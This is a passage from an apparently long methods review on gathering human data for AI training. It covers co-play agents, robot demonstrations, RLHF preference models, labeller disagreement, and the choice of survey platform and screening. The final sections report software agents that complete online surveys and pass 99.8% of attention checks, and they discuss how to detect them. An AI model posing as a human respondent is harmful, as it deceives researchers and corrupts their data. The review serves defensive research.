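They then recruited 114 people on Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform. Each participant played with every type of agent, so differences in skill between participants could not favour one type. The Fictitious Co-Play agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent, the population agent and an agent trained with a human clone. Participants also strongly preferred it as a partner.

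This result shows that an assistant can cooperate well with people without any human data in its training. It is weaker evidence that human data add nothing, because the comparison used little human data. Strouse and colleagues collected only five joint runs per kitchen and used half of them for the training clone, which provided about 6,000 timesteps of individual play per kitchen, compared with about 18,000 in the earlier study. Their clones' results were still comparable to the earlier ones, better in three kitchens and worse in two, so the shortage of data may not be the main problem.

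The more important difference is that one agent trained with 96 partners and the other with a single clone. A fair test of human data would use a varied set of partners in both cases. Knott and colleagues came closer by training assistants with 20 clones instead of one. These assistants scored higher with new partners and did better in hand-built tests with an obvious right response, such as taking over when the partner stops playing. The 20 clones learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random starting point, so clones of different groups of people might help more.

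Strouse and colleagues trained their agents without human recordings but used recordings to help decide which agents to test on people. They scored the agents with three kinds of machine partner, one of which was a model cloned from those recordings. A team with no recordings would have had only the other two kinds of partner to guide its choice.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested CoMeDi, which creates varied machine partners by searching for ones that cooperate badly with one another. In *Overcooked* trials, people scored an average of 3.25 with an expert human partner, and only the CoMeDi agent beat this (p = 0.045). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model to generate partners from simulated players, then fine-tunes it on a small amount of human play.

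A researcher who wants an assistant for a simple game should therefore try training it with varied machine partners before paying for recordings. These partners can't replace recordings for training a behaviour model, because they can be varied without acting like people. When Carroll and colleagues used their agents to predict participants' next actions, the self-play and population agents predicted poorly and the clones did reasonably well.

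### Large collections for robot learning

In robotics, the usual alternative to human recordings is learning by trial and error, which often fails on long tasks. A robot rewarded only for putting an object in the right bin may never do so by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from.

*RoboTurk* collected 2,218 successful demonstrations, totalling 137.5 hours of recordings, from contracted remote workers. The paper gives the system's running time as 20 hours in one passage and 22 in another, so on average six or seven people were working at once.

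Mandlekar and colleagues used the demonstrations only as starting points. The robot began each practice attempt from a situation a worker had reached, such as already gripping the object, and learned by trial and error from there. They trained ten robots for each amount of data and scored each robot from 0 to 1,000.

| Demonstrations | Average score, putting a can in a bin | Average score, fitting a nut on a peg |
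|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 278 | 381 |
| 10 | 273 | 663 |
| 100 | 385 | 575 |
| 1,000 | 641 | 775 |

None of the robots scored anything without demonstrations, so even one demonstration was useful. The evidence for collecting 1,000 is weaker. Scores varied widely within each group of ten robots because some never learned the task. The difference in scores between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations is only about 1.3 standard errors for the can and 1.0 for the nut, and differences of that size often arise by chance.

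For *Habitat-Web*, Ramrakhya and colleagues collected about 80,000 demonstrations of finding an object in an unfamiliar building and 12,000 of finding an object and putting it somewhere else. They estimate that a real robot would need 22,600 hours to make the same movements.

A robot trained to imitate 70,000 of the human searches found the object in 35.4% of test searches in new buildings. The best robot trained by trial and error found it in 34.6%, after 240,000 attempts. People succeeded 93.7% of the time. The researchers conclude that one human demonstration is as useful as about four of the robot's own attempts, although their figures give a ratio closer to 3.4. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two robots also differed in design.

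The advantage of imitating people was clearer on the longer task. The robot trained by imitation succeeded 17.5% of the time when the objects were in new places, while the one trained by trial and error never succeeded. The imitation-trained robot's success rate fell to 8.3% in buildings it had not seen in training.

Human demonstrations can train a robot better than computer-generated ones. In one comparison, a program that knew every object's location generated 114,000 shortest routes, which averaged 67 steps. People recorded 35,000 searches, which averaged 243 steps, so the shortest routes had nearly as many steps in total. A robot trained to imitate the human searches succeeded 31.6% of the time, compared with 4.4% for one trained on the shortest routes. The program never had to look for anything, so its routes contained no searching to copy, whereas people looked into rooms, turned round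 to see more and went back to places they had missed.

More data helped only when it came from similar buildings. The success rate rose as Ramrakhya and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 4,000 to 70,000, but fell slightly, to 33.8%, when they added 10,000 from a different collection of scanned buildings.

### Several actions for one situation

A recording shows only the action the person took, even when several others would have been just as good. Suppose a robot has to pick up a red cube and a blue cube, in either order. A recording that starts with the red cube gives a model no evidence that starting with the blue one is also acceptable.

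*CrowdMAPS* (Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) collected people's choices for a real robot arm through a web page. A researcher first guided the robot through a task while the system recorded it. The system then rebuilt important moments as 3D scenes on the page, where remote annotators dragged a virtual gripper to another position that would also be a good next step. They didn't need a robot, and many could work at once. The 47 annotators were mostly students, and 79% had never used a robot arm. On the four tasks with timing data, the median answer took between 7 and 12 seconds.

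Robots succeeded in 38.7% of attempts on average with only the recorded action at each of these moments, and in 74.2% with ten actions per moment. To check whether any variation would have worked as well, the researchers replaced the annotators' answers with small random changes to the recorded action. The success rate was then 43.3%, so the annotators' answers contained information about the task.

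The extra answers also helped more than extra demonstrations. In a second test across five tasks, adding data with ten actions per moment gave an average score of 73 out of 100, compared with 53 for adding expert demonstrations. Both took a little over two hours of robot time. But the annotation method needed about 1.5 times as much human time to reach the same performance, so it makes sense when robot time is scarcer than human time.

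A researcher checked every answer by hand and accepted between 51% and 98%, depending on the task. One condition was that the answer had to follow the strategy chosen for the original recording, so a sensible answer that used another strategy was rejected. The accepted answers are good training data for a robot, but their frequencies don't show how often people would choose each action. Anyone building a behaviour model would need to keep the rejected answers as well.

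The robot also never carried out the alternative actions, so the data do not show what they would have led to. A trained robot that often chooses these actions may reach situations that nobody recorded. Song and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the recorded actions more weight in training.

### Acting and watching

The *CrowdMAPS* annotators had time to think about a still scene and faced no consequences for being wrong, so their answers are closer to judgements about what would be good than to records of what they would do with a robot moving in front of them. A player in a live game has to act before the situation changes, so the recording includes slow reactions and slips. Researchers who want to predict how people behave under time pressure therefore need participants to act, but they can use a still or a video to learn which action people consider best.

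Videos give researchers more control than a simulator does. Hundreds of people can judge the same ten-second clip without learning to use the simulator. Researchers can also show events that would rarely happen in live play, such as a robot cutting across someone's path.

A video shows how an agent behaves with one particular partner, and a viewer's judgement of the agent can depend on who that partner is. The self-play agents in *Overcooked* worked very well with copies of themselves, so a viewer who saw only those runs would have had little reason to criticise them. When people played with these agents in the ring-shaped kitchen, the person and the agent kept colliding until the person gave way.

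Scores from live play can mislead in the opposite direction, because people adapt to a bad partner and the team still does fairly well. Strouse and colleagues therefore asked participants after every two games which of their last two partners they preferred, and how strongly. This adds little time to a session and reveals annoyance that isn't reflected in the score. A researcher can also show recordings of those games to other people and ask them the same question, to find out whether people who watch a game give the same answer as those who played it.

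## Asking people which of two behaviours they prefer

People might compare two short clips of a robot, or two answers a language model wrote to the same question. The researcher then fits a preference model to their choices, so that the behaviours they picked tend to score higher. When another system trains on those scores, researchers call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

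### Fitting the scores

The preference model converts two scores into a probability with the noisy-choice formula, using the scores as utilities and setting b to 1. Training then minimises this loss, summed over all comparisons:

loss = −[m₁ ln P(1 beats 2) + m₂ ln P(2 beats 1)]

If the person picks behaviour 1, m₁ is 1 and m₂ is 0. If they pick behaviour 2, the values swap, and if they call the two equal, both are 0.5. The loss is large when the model gives the person's choice a low probability.

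Suppose a model for a delivery game scores a clip by adding one weight for each coin the van collects and another for each roadblock it hits. Both weights start at zero. In clip 1 the van collects two coins and hits one roadblock, and in clip 2 it does neither. Both clips score zero, so the model gives each a 0.5 probability of being picked. The person picks clip 1, which gives a loss of 0.69.

Each weight then changes by the step size, times one minus the probability of the person's answer, times the chosen clip's count minus the other clip's. With a step size of 0.4, the coin weight rises by 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.4 and the roadblock weight by 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2. Clip 1 now scores 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1, so its probability is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

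This update also gave roadblocks a positive weight, because the clip the person preferred happened to contain one. Suppose the next two clips differ only in a roadblock, and the person picks the clip without it. The model had given that choice a probability of 0.45, so the roadblock weight falls by 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22, to −0.02. A neural network has far more weights, but it learns from comparisons in the same way and makes the same kind of mistake when two features always appear together.

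### The 2017 experiments

Researchers had already trained simple systems from comparisons before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to large neural networks. Three processes ran at the same time: a program acted in a simulator, contractors compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, and a reward model trained on all their answers so far. The program learned to earn higher scores from the reward model.

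The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description, then compared clips lasting one to two seconds. They took three to five seconds per answer on average. The researchers collected 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. They estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing needed to train the program.

Every task had a built-in score, which the researchers hid from the program. They used it to measure success and to simulate a labeller who always picks the clip with the higher score. On the robot tasks, people's answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. On most of the games, people's answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. These comparisons are rough because the researchers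 ran each task only once with people's answers but averaged three or five runs with simulated ones.

Human answers worked better than simulated ones on a task with a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. They also worked better in a racing game, where people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car. Human answers can therefore be more useful than the built-in score, though part of the success came from what the researchers told people to look for.

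The timing of the questions mattered too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In *Pong*, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, producing endless rallies. The early clips came from an unskilled program, so they contained few examples of the behaviour that appeared later.

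Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, a model that gives one clip a 99.9% probability of being preferred has a loss of 6.9 if the person chooses the other clip by mistake. With it, the loss is 3.0, so a single mistake distorts the scores less.

### What people compare

The 2017 model scores a clip by adding up the reward at each step, a total known as the partial return. This total ignores the situation at the end of the clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. If the clip ends just before the crash, the car has lost no reward. A car that scrapes the wall while escaping a crash has lost a little, so its partial return is lower, although most people would probably prefer its driving.

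Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how far a clip falls short of the best available course, which they call regret. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

V is the total reward that a perfect player could still collect from a given position. A clip with no mistakes has zero regret, and lower regret is better. The same noisy-choice formula uses the difference in regret to predict which clip the person will prefer.

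They tested both accounts with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. On any other move, it loses 1 on white road or 2 on brick. A coin in the cell adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. If the van drives into a house or the edge of the grid, it stays where it was and still loses the amount for the surface it is on.

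In one example, the van is on a straight road, five moves from its destination. The next cell is brick and all the others are white. In clip A, the van drives three cells towards the destination, and in clip B it drives three cells away from it.

| | Clip A: towards the destination | Clip B: away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 − 1 − 1 = −4 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 |
| Best total still available at the end | 49 | 42 |
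| Regret, given V(start) = 45 | 45 − (−4 + 49) = 0 | 45 − (−3 + 42) = 6 |
| Chance of being preferred, by partial return | 27% | 73% |
| Chance of being preferred, by regret | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Knox and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk to find out which account fits real answers. Participants learned the rules, with the rewards expressed in dollars, and drove the van on practice maps. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, choosing one clip or answering "same" or "can't tell". The researchers removed people who did badly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

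Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. On comparisons held back for testing, its average loss was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Regret typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, and partial return about 54%. Neither predicts individual answers well, perhaps partly because Knox and colleagues designed the game so that bad moves are easy to spot but the best one is often hard to find.

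The position at the end of the clip also influenced people's choices. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

### What the wrong account does to the reward

If people judge by regret but a researcher fits a partial-return model to their choices, the learned rewards can be the reverse of the true ones. In the example, the van crosses one brick cell and two white ones in clip A, and three white ones in clip B. Most people would choose clip A. A reward model that scores only the road surface can fit that choice only by giving brick a higher reward than white road.

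Enough data can compensate for using the weaker account. Knox and colleagues split the human comparisons into training sets of different sizes, used each account to learn a reward from each set, and calculated the best way to drive under that reward. They counted driving as near-optimal if it achieved at least 90% of the possible improvement over random moves. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret account led to near-optimal driving more often than the other account. With about 180 or more, both always did, though regret still had a higher average score in nearly every case.

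The partial-return account needed extra data to do this well. Adding the same amount to the reward for every move doesn't change the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length, so that amount can't be inferred from people's choices between them. But it can change the best plan. With a reward of −1 per move, the van should hurry to its destination, whereas with +1 per move it may do better to drive around forever. Knox and colleagues therefore collected extra comparisons solely for the partial-return account, including clips that ended early. Without them, the reward learned under that account produced worse driving than random moves. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by making every run the same length.

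The two accounts agree when both clips start in the same position and continue until the task is over, because no reward is left to collect at the end. Researchers can therefore avoid choosing between the accounts by showing complete runs, though they will get fewer answers per hour. The choice matters less for language models at present, since most comparisons are between single complete answers. It would matter more if people compared excerpts from long conversations or from an agent's unfinished work.

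### Changing how people answer

Researchers can try to get people to choose according to a particular preference model, rather than look for the model that best fits their choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game. They showed one group each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling them to use the number. They taught a second group to calculate one of the two quantities and practise choosing by it. For a third group, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

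| Change | Intended account | People (changed / control) | Answers moved towards it? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Number displayed | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
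| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Better |

The last column is a judgement based on graphs of how often the learned reward led to near-optimal driving, not on a statistical test. Training people to use partial return made the learned reward worse, which the researchers say is because a reward is hard to recover from partial return. Yet they write in their conclusion that every form of training improved the learned reward.

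Regret training did not carry over to a second game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning new rules tired people, and those participants reported more trouble concentrating. The training also had less room to improve results, because untrained people already answered more in line with regret than with partial return.

The effect of a new question can be hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where the van ended up, including by good or bad luck. The answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck, but not significantly towards the account the researchers intended.

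The p-values make the results for training and question wording look stronger than they are. The statistical tests compared hundreds of answers, but these came from only nine or ten people per group, and each person's 50 answers reflect the same habits. The researchers also removed participants who failed their checks. In the first training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 1 of 11 from the group that learned regret, so the remaining groups may differ despite random assignment. In the question experiment, they removed 33 of 60 people.

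### Correcting errors or shaping preferences

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues maintain that they changed only how people expressed their preferences. Participants had learned what every coin and sheep was worth, and those values stayed the same whichever question they answered. The new wording would then work like a survey that specifies income before tax, which gets everyone to report the same quantity without changing what they earn. Most of the learned rewards led to better driving as measured by the true rewards, which supports this interpretation.

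On the opposing reading, the interface helps create the preference it records. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves cite work that treats comparisons as survey answers rather than readings of a stable preference, and experiments in which people overrode their own judgement because they believed their answers would train a system. Someone who compares two replies to a grieving friend may have no fixed sense of how much tact and honesty matter, and being asked which reply is more helpful could determine how much weight they give each.

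The delivery experiments can't rule this out, because the researchers supplied the values. When nobody knows the true reward, better agreement with the assumed model is not evidence of a better reward. People trained to count coins will give answers that fit a coin-counting model very well, even if they care about something else. A more independent check would be to train one system on each set of answers and ask people who saw neither interface which system they would rather use.

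Training labellers may improve a reward model by making their answers easier to interpret, but it distorts the data for a behaviour model, which is supposed to predict people who have not had the training.

### Clip length, ties and visible scores

A clip has to be long enough for people to understand what is happening. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out the situation, so the researchers looked for the shortest length beyond which answering time grew in proportion to the clip. The program still never got past the first level of the game *Q\*bert* with human answers, possibly because the one- to two-second clips were too confusing.

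An "about equal" button lets people answer honestly when neither clip is better. If they have to choose and pick at random, the average effect on the scores is the same as recording a tie, but each answer adds noise. If they always pick the clip on the left, their answers also add a bias unless the researcher randomises the sides. But people can also use the button to get through the task quickly, so the researcher should check how often each person clicks it.

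"Can't tell" needs a separate button from "tie", because a tie is evidence that two clips deserve similar scores and "can't tell" is not. Christiano et al. and Knox et al. both discarded "can't tell" answers. Recording how often they occur would still be useful, because a high rate suggests that the clips are too short or the instructions unclear.

In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), five volunteers compared clips of a robot arm opening a window. The screen showed each clip's total reward as a "soft reference", and the researchers asked the volunteers to avoid ties so that all 400 questions would produce a decision. The new training method learned faster from these answers than an established one. The volunteers' choices may partly reflect the displayed reward, since showing a number in the delivery game changed people's answers even though nobody had told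 them to use it.

Most real uses have no true score to display. A researcher could show the reward model's current estimate instead, but people who trusted it would tend to confirm its mistakes. If a score has to be shown, the researcher could hide it for a random share of the questions to measure how much people rely on it.

### When labellers disagree

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) cites an earlier study of comparisons, which found that people made errors on 12% to 37% of questions. If two people each make errors 12% of the time, independently, they agree on 79% of questions. At 37%, they agree on only 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

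A researcher can't distinguish carelessness from differences in taste by the agreement rate alone. Two people who each make random errors on 30% of questions agree 58% of the time. But if 70% of labellers always prefer short answers from a language model and 30% always prefer long ones, two labellers picked at random also agree 58% of the time, and nobody has made a mistake. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs to know who gave each answer, because in the second case the same people disagree with the majority every time.

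Public datasets of comparisons between language-model answers often make this impossible. Chhan and colleagues note that these datasets typically don't include both several people's answers to the same question and a code identifying each person, partly because collecting several answers to each question is expensive. Researchers who collect new comparisons should record such a code and have several people answer at least some of the same questions.

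A researcher can compare how often labellers agree with each other and give the reliable ones more weight, even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose one labeller is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The accurate labeller agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, while the other two agree with each other on 52%. The labeller who agrees most with the others is probably the most accurate. A majority vote of the three is right 79% of the time, so following the accurate labeller alone would be better.

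*Crowd-PrefRL* applies this idea to larger groups using an existing technique called the Spectral Meta-Learner. It records each answer as +1 or −1 and builds a table of how strongly each pair of labellers' answers vary together. The table's main pattern, its leading eigenvector, gives each person a weight, and the sign of the weighted sum of their answers decides the group's answer. In the formula as the paper states it, the table also includes how much each person's own answers vary, which makes the weights more equal in a small group. The three labellers above would get weights in the ratio 1 to 0.77 to 0.77, so the two weaker ones could still outvote the accurate one.

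Chhan and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups of 7, 11 and 15 labellers, most with error rates between 15% and 40%. It usually recovered the right answers more often than a majority vote, especially when some labellers were much more accurate than others. But the simulated labellers made independent errors, as the method assumes. Real people who watch the same confusing clip may misread it in the same way, and the method would then give the most weight to those who share the mistake.

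It also assumes that most people want the same thing. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority gets a low or negative weight, whether they are careless or hold a minority view. Chhan and colleagues suggest using the weights to find groups with different goals, which would let a researcher train a separate reward model for each group instead of discarding the smaller ones.

With 15 answers to every question, the same budget covers only a fifteenth as many questions as it would with one answer each. It would be cheaper to have every labeller answer a small shared set, estimate each labeller's reliability from it, and have only one labeller answer each remaining question. The researcher could then estimate each labeller's chance of answering at random instead of fixing it at 10% for everyone.

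## Choosing a platform and screening out careless and automated answers

Many of the datasets described so far, including choices13k and the *Overcooked* recordings, came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The platform shut permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its closing notice (Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2026). Researchers who want to add to those datasets now have to recruit elsewhere, and any difference between old and new answers may come from the participants rather than the questions. They can check for this by first giving the new participants a few hundred of the old problems.

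### Where to recruit

Mechanical Turk was an open marketplace for small tasks, many of which paid a few cents. Researchers paid only after accepting the work (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026), so a participant could finish a task and earn nothing. If the researcher made no decision within 30 days, the platform approved the work automatically.

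The alternatives differ in how they find people. A direct panel, such as Prolific, signs up its own participants and keeps a record of each person's past work. A survey marketplace sends a questionnaire to people from many suppliers, so the researcher may not know who recruited them. Labelling firms hire people under contract, often for their expertise. Contractors who judge thousands of clips become practised at it, which helps when training a preference model but makes them a poor sample of ordinary people for a behaviour model.

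*Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compared Mechanical Turk, Prolific, CloudResearch, the survey company Qualtrics and a pool of university students. Participants on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely than the others to pass attention checks, follow instructions and give meaningful answers. CloudResearch's products at that time included a vetted group of Mechanical Turk workers, so its result may not apply to its current products.

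A larger comparison, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), found a similar ranking. It measured seven aspects of behaviour among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Direct panels did better than marketplaces on nearly every measure, and platforms that mix the two approaches came in between. Gordon works for Prolific, which benefits from this result. Neither comparison covers contracted labelling firms, so a researcher who hires one should test its workers on questions with known answers.

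Gordon and colleagues also found that direct panels had higher listed prices but were the cheapest source of data of acceptable quality. Suppose a panel charges $3 per participant and 95% of the answers are usable, while a marketplace charges $2 and 60% are usable. Each usable answer costs $3.16 from the panel and $3.33 from the marketplace. The researcher using the marketplace also has to find the unusable 40%, and will miss some of it. When comparing quotes, researchers should include every charge. Prolific, for example, adds a platform fee and any VAT to the participant's reward.

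Fast recruitment can unbalance a sample by country. For a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,500 people on Prolific in one day, from about 168,000 active workers in the US, the UK and Canada. The survey opened during the British morning, and 71% of participants were from the UK, compared with 32% of the active workers. Releasing places in batches across the day would reduce this imbalance.

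### Inattention, false claims, chatbots and software agents

Inattentive participants answer without reading, so their choices hardly change when the payoffs do, and they often favour one side of the screen or the first option in a list. Attention checks catch many of these people, but the rule for excluding people has to allow for honest slips. Suppose an attentive person misclicks on 1% of check questions. With four questions, removing everyone who fails at least one would lose 3.9% of attentive people, while removing only those who fail at least two would lose 0.06%. The lenient rule also misses more careless people. Someone who picks at random between two answers has a 94% chance of failing at least one question and a 69% chance of failing at least two.

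An attention check shouldn't use the choices that the model has to learn. Some people take $5 over $10, and removing all of them would teach the model that nobody does. The choices13k rule against repeatedly choosing the same side of the screen avoids this problem if the gambles are randomly assigned to sides, because it doesn't depend on which gamble the person preferred.

Answering time is a weaker test. In the Pew Research Center report *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) notes that checks for very fast answers or repeated use of the same option miss most "bogus respondents", people who make no effort to answer truthfully and only want to finish quickly and collect the reward.

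Some participants make false claims about themselves, often to qualify for a study. A common sign is that far too many people report a rare trait. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* cites a Pew study in which 12% of adults under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Such claims were even more common in some other groups.

To catch false claims, a researcher can ask about a trait in an earlier survey that doesn't reveal which answer will qualify someone for the main study. The researcher then asks again in the main study and removes people whose answers conflict. Birth year works better for this than occupation, because honest people change jobs. Identity documents confirm only what is printed on them, so a passport shows someone's age but not whether they drive to work.

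A participant who uses a chatbot may leave traces in written answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) quotes one that included "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". A choice between two gambles leaves no such trace, and if the chatbot calculates average payoffs, its choices will look like an unusually careful person's. A behaviour model trained on them may underestimate how much people dislike risk.

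Records of copying and pasting provide some evidence of chatbot use, but honest participants copy and paste too. A later version of that paper, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, reports that 45% of participants in a pilot on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. They weren't necessarily all using chatbots, because people also copy a question to translate it or paste in an answer they wrote in another program. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends blocking copy and paste, which makes chatbots less convenient to use but also inconveniences these honest participants.

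A software agent can complete an entire survey without a human. Researchers designed attention checks to catch human error, and *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* warns that language models may get past simple ones. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says in *AI agent debate* that when the company's team ran agents through a survey, the agents scored at or above the human average on nearly every measure of quality. If such agents are in a sample, removing the lowest-scoring participants will increase the agents' share of the sample.

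Checks for AI agents look at how a participant uses the page, including mouse movements and pace. These checks can wrongly flag people who use assistive technology, and Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* advises against using its agent check in studies that require such technology. Prolific's check also works with only four survey and experiment tools, so a researcher who builds a simulator on a separate website will need another method.

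Poor answers alone do not show that a bot wrote them. In 2022, two researchers reported that humans had written less than 3% of the responses in their sample and blamed bots for the rest. Later papers attributed most of the poor answers to people, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. CloudResearch's *AI bots and the real threat to online research data quality* also attributes most fraud to people. It puts the share of fraudulent or unusable survey responses at 30–40%, though CloudResearch sells screening.

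### Pew's test of three screening methods

Mercer tested three ways of removing bogus respondents from a survey of 11,114 US adults in November 2024. CloudResearch supplied the participants from a marketplace called Lucid. The survey ran for six days.

One method used four trap questions whose true answer was almost certainly no. They asked whether people used a social media platform that does not exist, had received money from an agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station or had served on a rare type of icebreaker. Between 6% and 10% of respondents said yes to each question, and 18% said yes to at least one.

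Another method was Sentry, a prescreening service that CloudResearch sells. Before the survey starts, it asks a few questions, checks a written answer and examines technical data about the person's device and location. Sentry normally turns away people who fail, but Mercer let them continue so that he could compare results with and without them. Nearly half of participants failed at least one check, and 70% of those had a problem with their written answer.

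The remaining method was to look for each respondent in a commercial voter file, a national database of registered voters. Only 49% of respondents agreed to give their name and address, and Mercer found a match for 73% of those who did, so the method kept 36% of the sample.

Mercer couldn't observe which respondents were bogus, so he compared signs of poor data before and after applying each screening method. He separately weighted the respondents who remained after each screening to resemble the adult population.

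| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average effect of answer order, in percentage points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

The order effect is the change in the share of people who choose an answer when it appears first instead of last. Attentive people should show almost no order effect. Trap questions and prescreening each reduced it by about half.

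Voter-file matching made the data slightly worse because it removed mostly genuine people. Respondents who declined to give their contact details were more likely to be genuine than those who agreed. Only 3% of those who declined answered yes to at least ten questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, possibly someone else.

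Trap questions worked about as well as prescreening while removing 3,406 fewer people. Some of the extra people prescreening removed may have been good participants, although nobody knows how many. But prescreening turns people away before the survey, so a bad batch wastes fewer interviews. It also left a higher share of relevant written answers, 80% compared with 74%, perhaps because it includes a written question.

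The fall in yes answers is partly a result of the methods themselves, because anyone who says yes to everything will fail a trap question whose right answer is no, and Sentry also screens for this habit. The order effect tests the methods more independently, because no trap question depended on the order of the answers.

Screening also made one estimate less accurate. Before screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48% each among people who said they had voted in the 2024 presidential election. That matched Harris's real share and was 2 points below Trump's. Harris led by 3 points after screening with trap questions, by 6 after prescreening and by 7 after voter-file matching. Mercer suggests that bogus respondents tended to name the winner, which had hidden a surplus of Harris voters among the genuine respondents. An overall estimate can therefore match the true figure because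 two errors cancel out, and a model trained on the individual answers would learn both errors.

### The dispute over software agents

A public dispute began in late 2025 over whether careful-looking answers still indicate a human. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) reports building a software agent that could complete surveys unaided. It passed 99.8% of standard checks, including logic puzzles and questions designed to expose software. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person.

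Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that passing a survey's checks is much easier than getting into a panel and staying there. An agent on Prolific or CloudResearch would need an account with a believable history and would have to avoid attracting attention across many studies. They also accuse Westwood of mixing up people who ask a chatbot for help, agents that a person sends to a survey, and agents that join a panel without human involvement.

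They also complain that nobody can reproduce the result because Westwood withheld his code. This is a fair objection to the exact figure, though publishing a working agent would also have given it to people who want to cheat. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. Of the reply's five authors, Gordon works at Prolific and Rothschild used to advise the company.

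The reply disputes how often agents take part in real studies, not whether they can pass ordinary checks. Gordon and colleagues tried to measure this on their ten platforms, and detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer everywhere else. These agents behaved more like old-fashioned bots than like language models. Differences in quality between human participants on different types of platform mattered several times more than agents did.

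Their main test was an automated check of the environment in which each respondent completed the survey. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a trial in which Prolific's checker identified all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 2.4%, so the respondents flagged outside Mechanical Turk could all be people. The trial also used only five AI systems, so it is weak evidence of how often the checker would miss an agent built in another way.

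A different set of tests produced much higher figures. The preprint by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, reports that 6% to 41% of participants failed the tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Only 2.4% of people tested in person failed. If genuine online participants failed at that same rate and every agent failed, agents would make up 4% to 40% of the samples. But people may pay less attention at home than with a researcher in the room, so some of those failures could be due to carelessness.

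The two studies can't both be right about every platform unless their samples differed greatly. In both, the choice of platform made a large difference. A researcher can give the same tests to a pilot sample from the intended platform and to people in person, then compare the failure rates.

### Direct evidence of chatbot use

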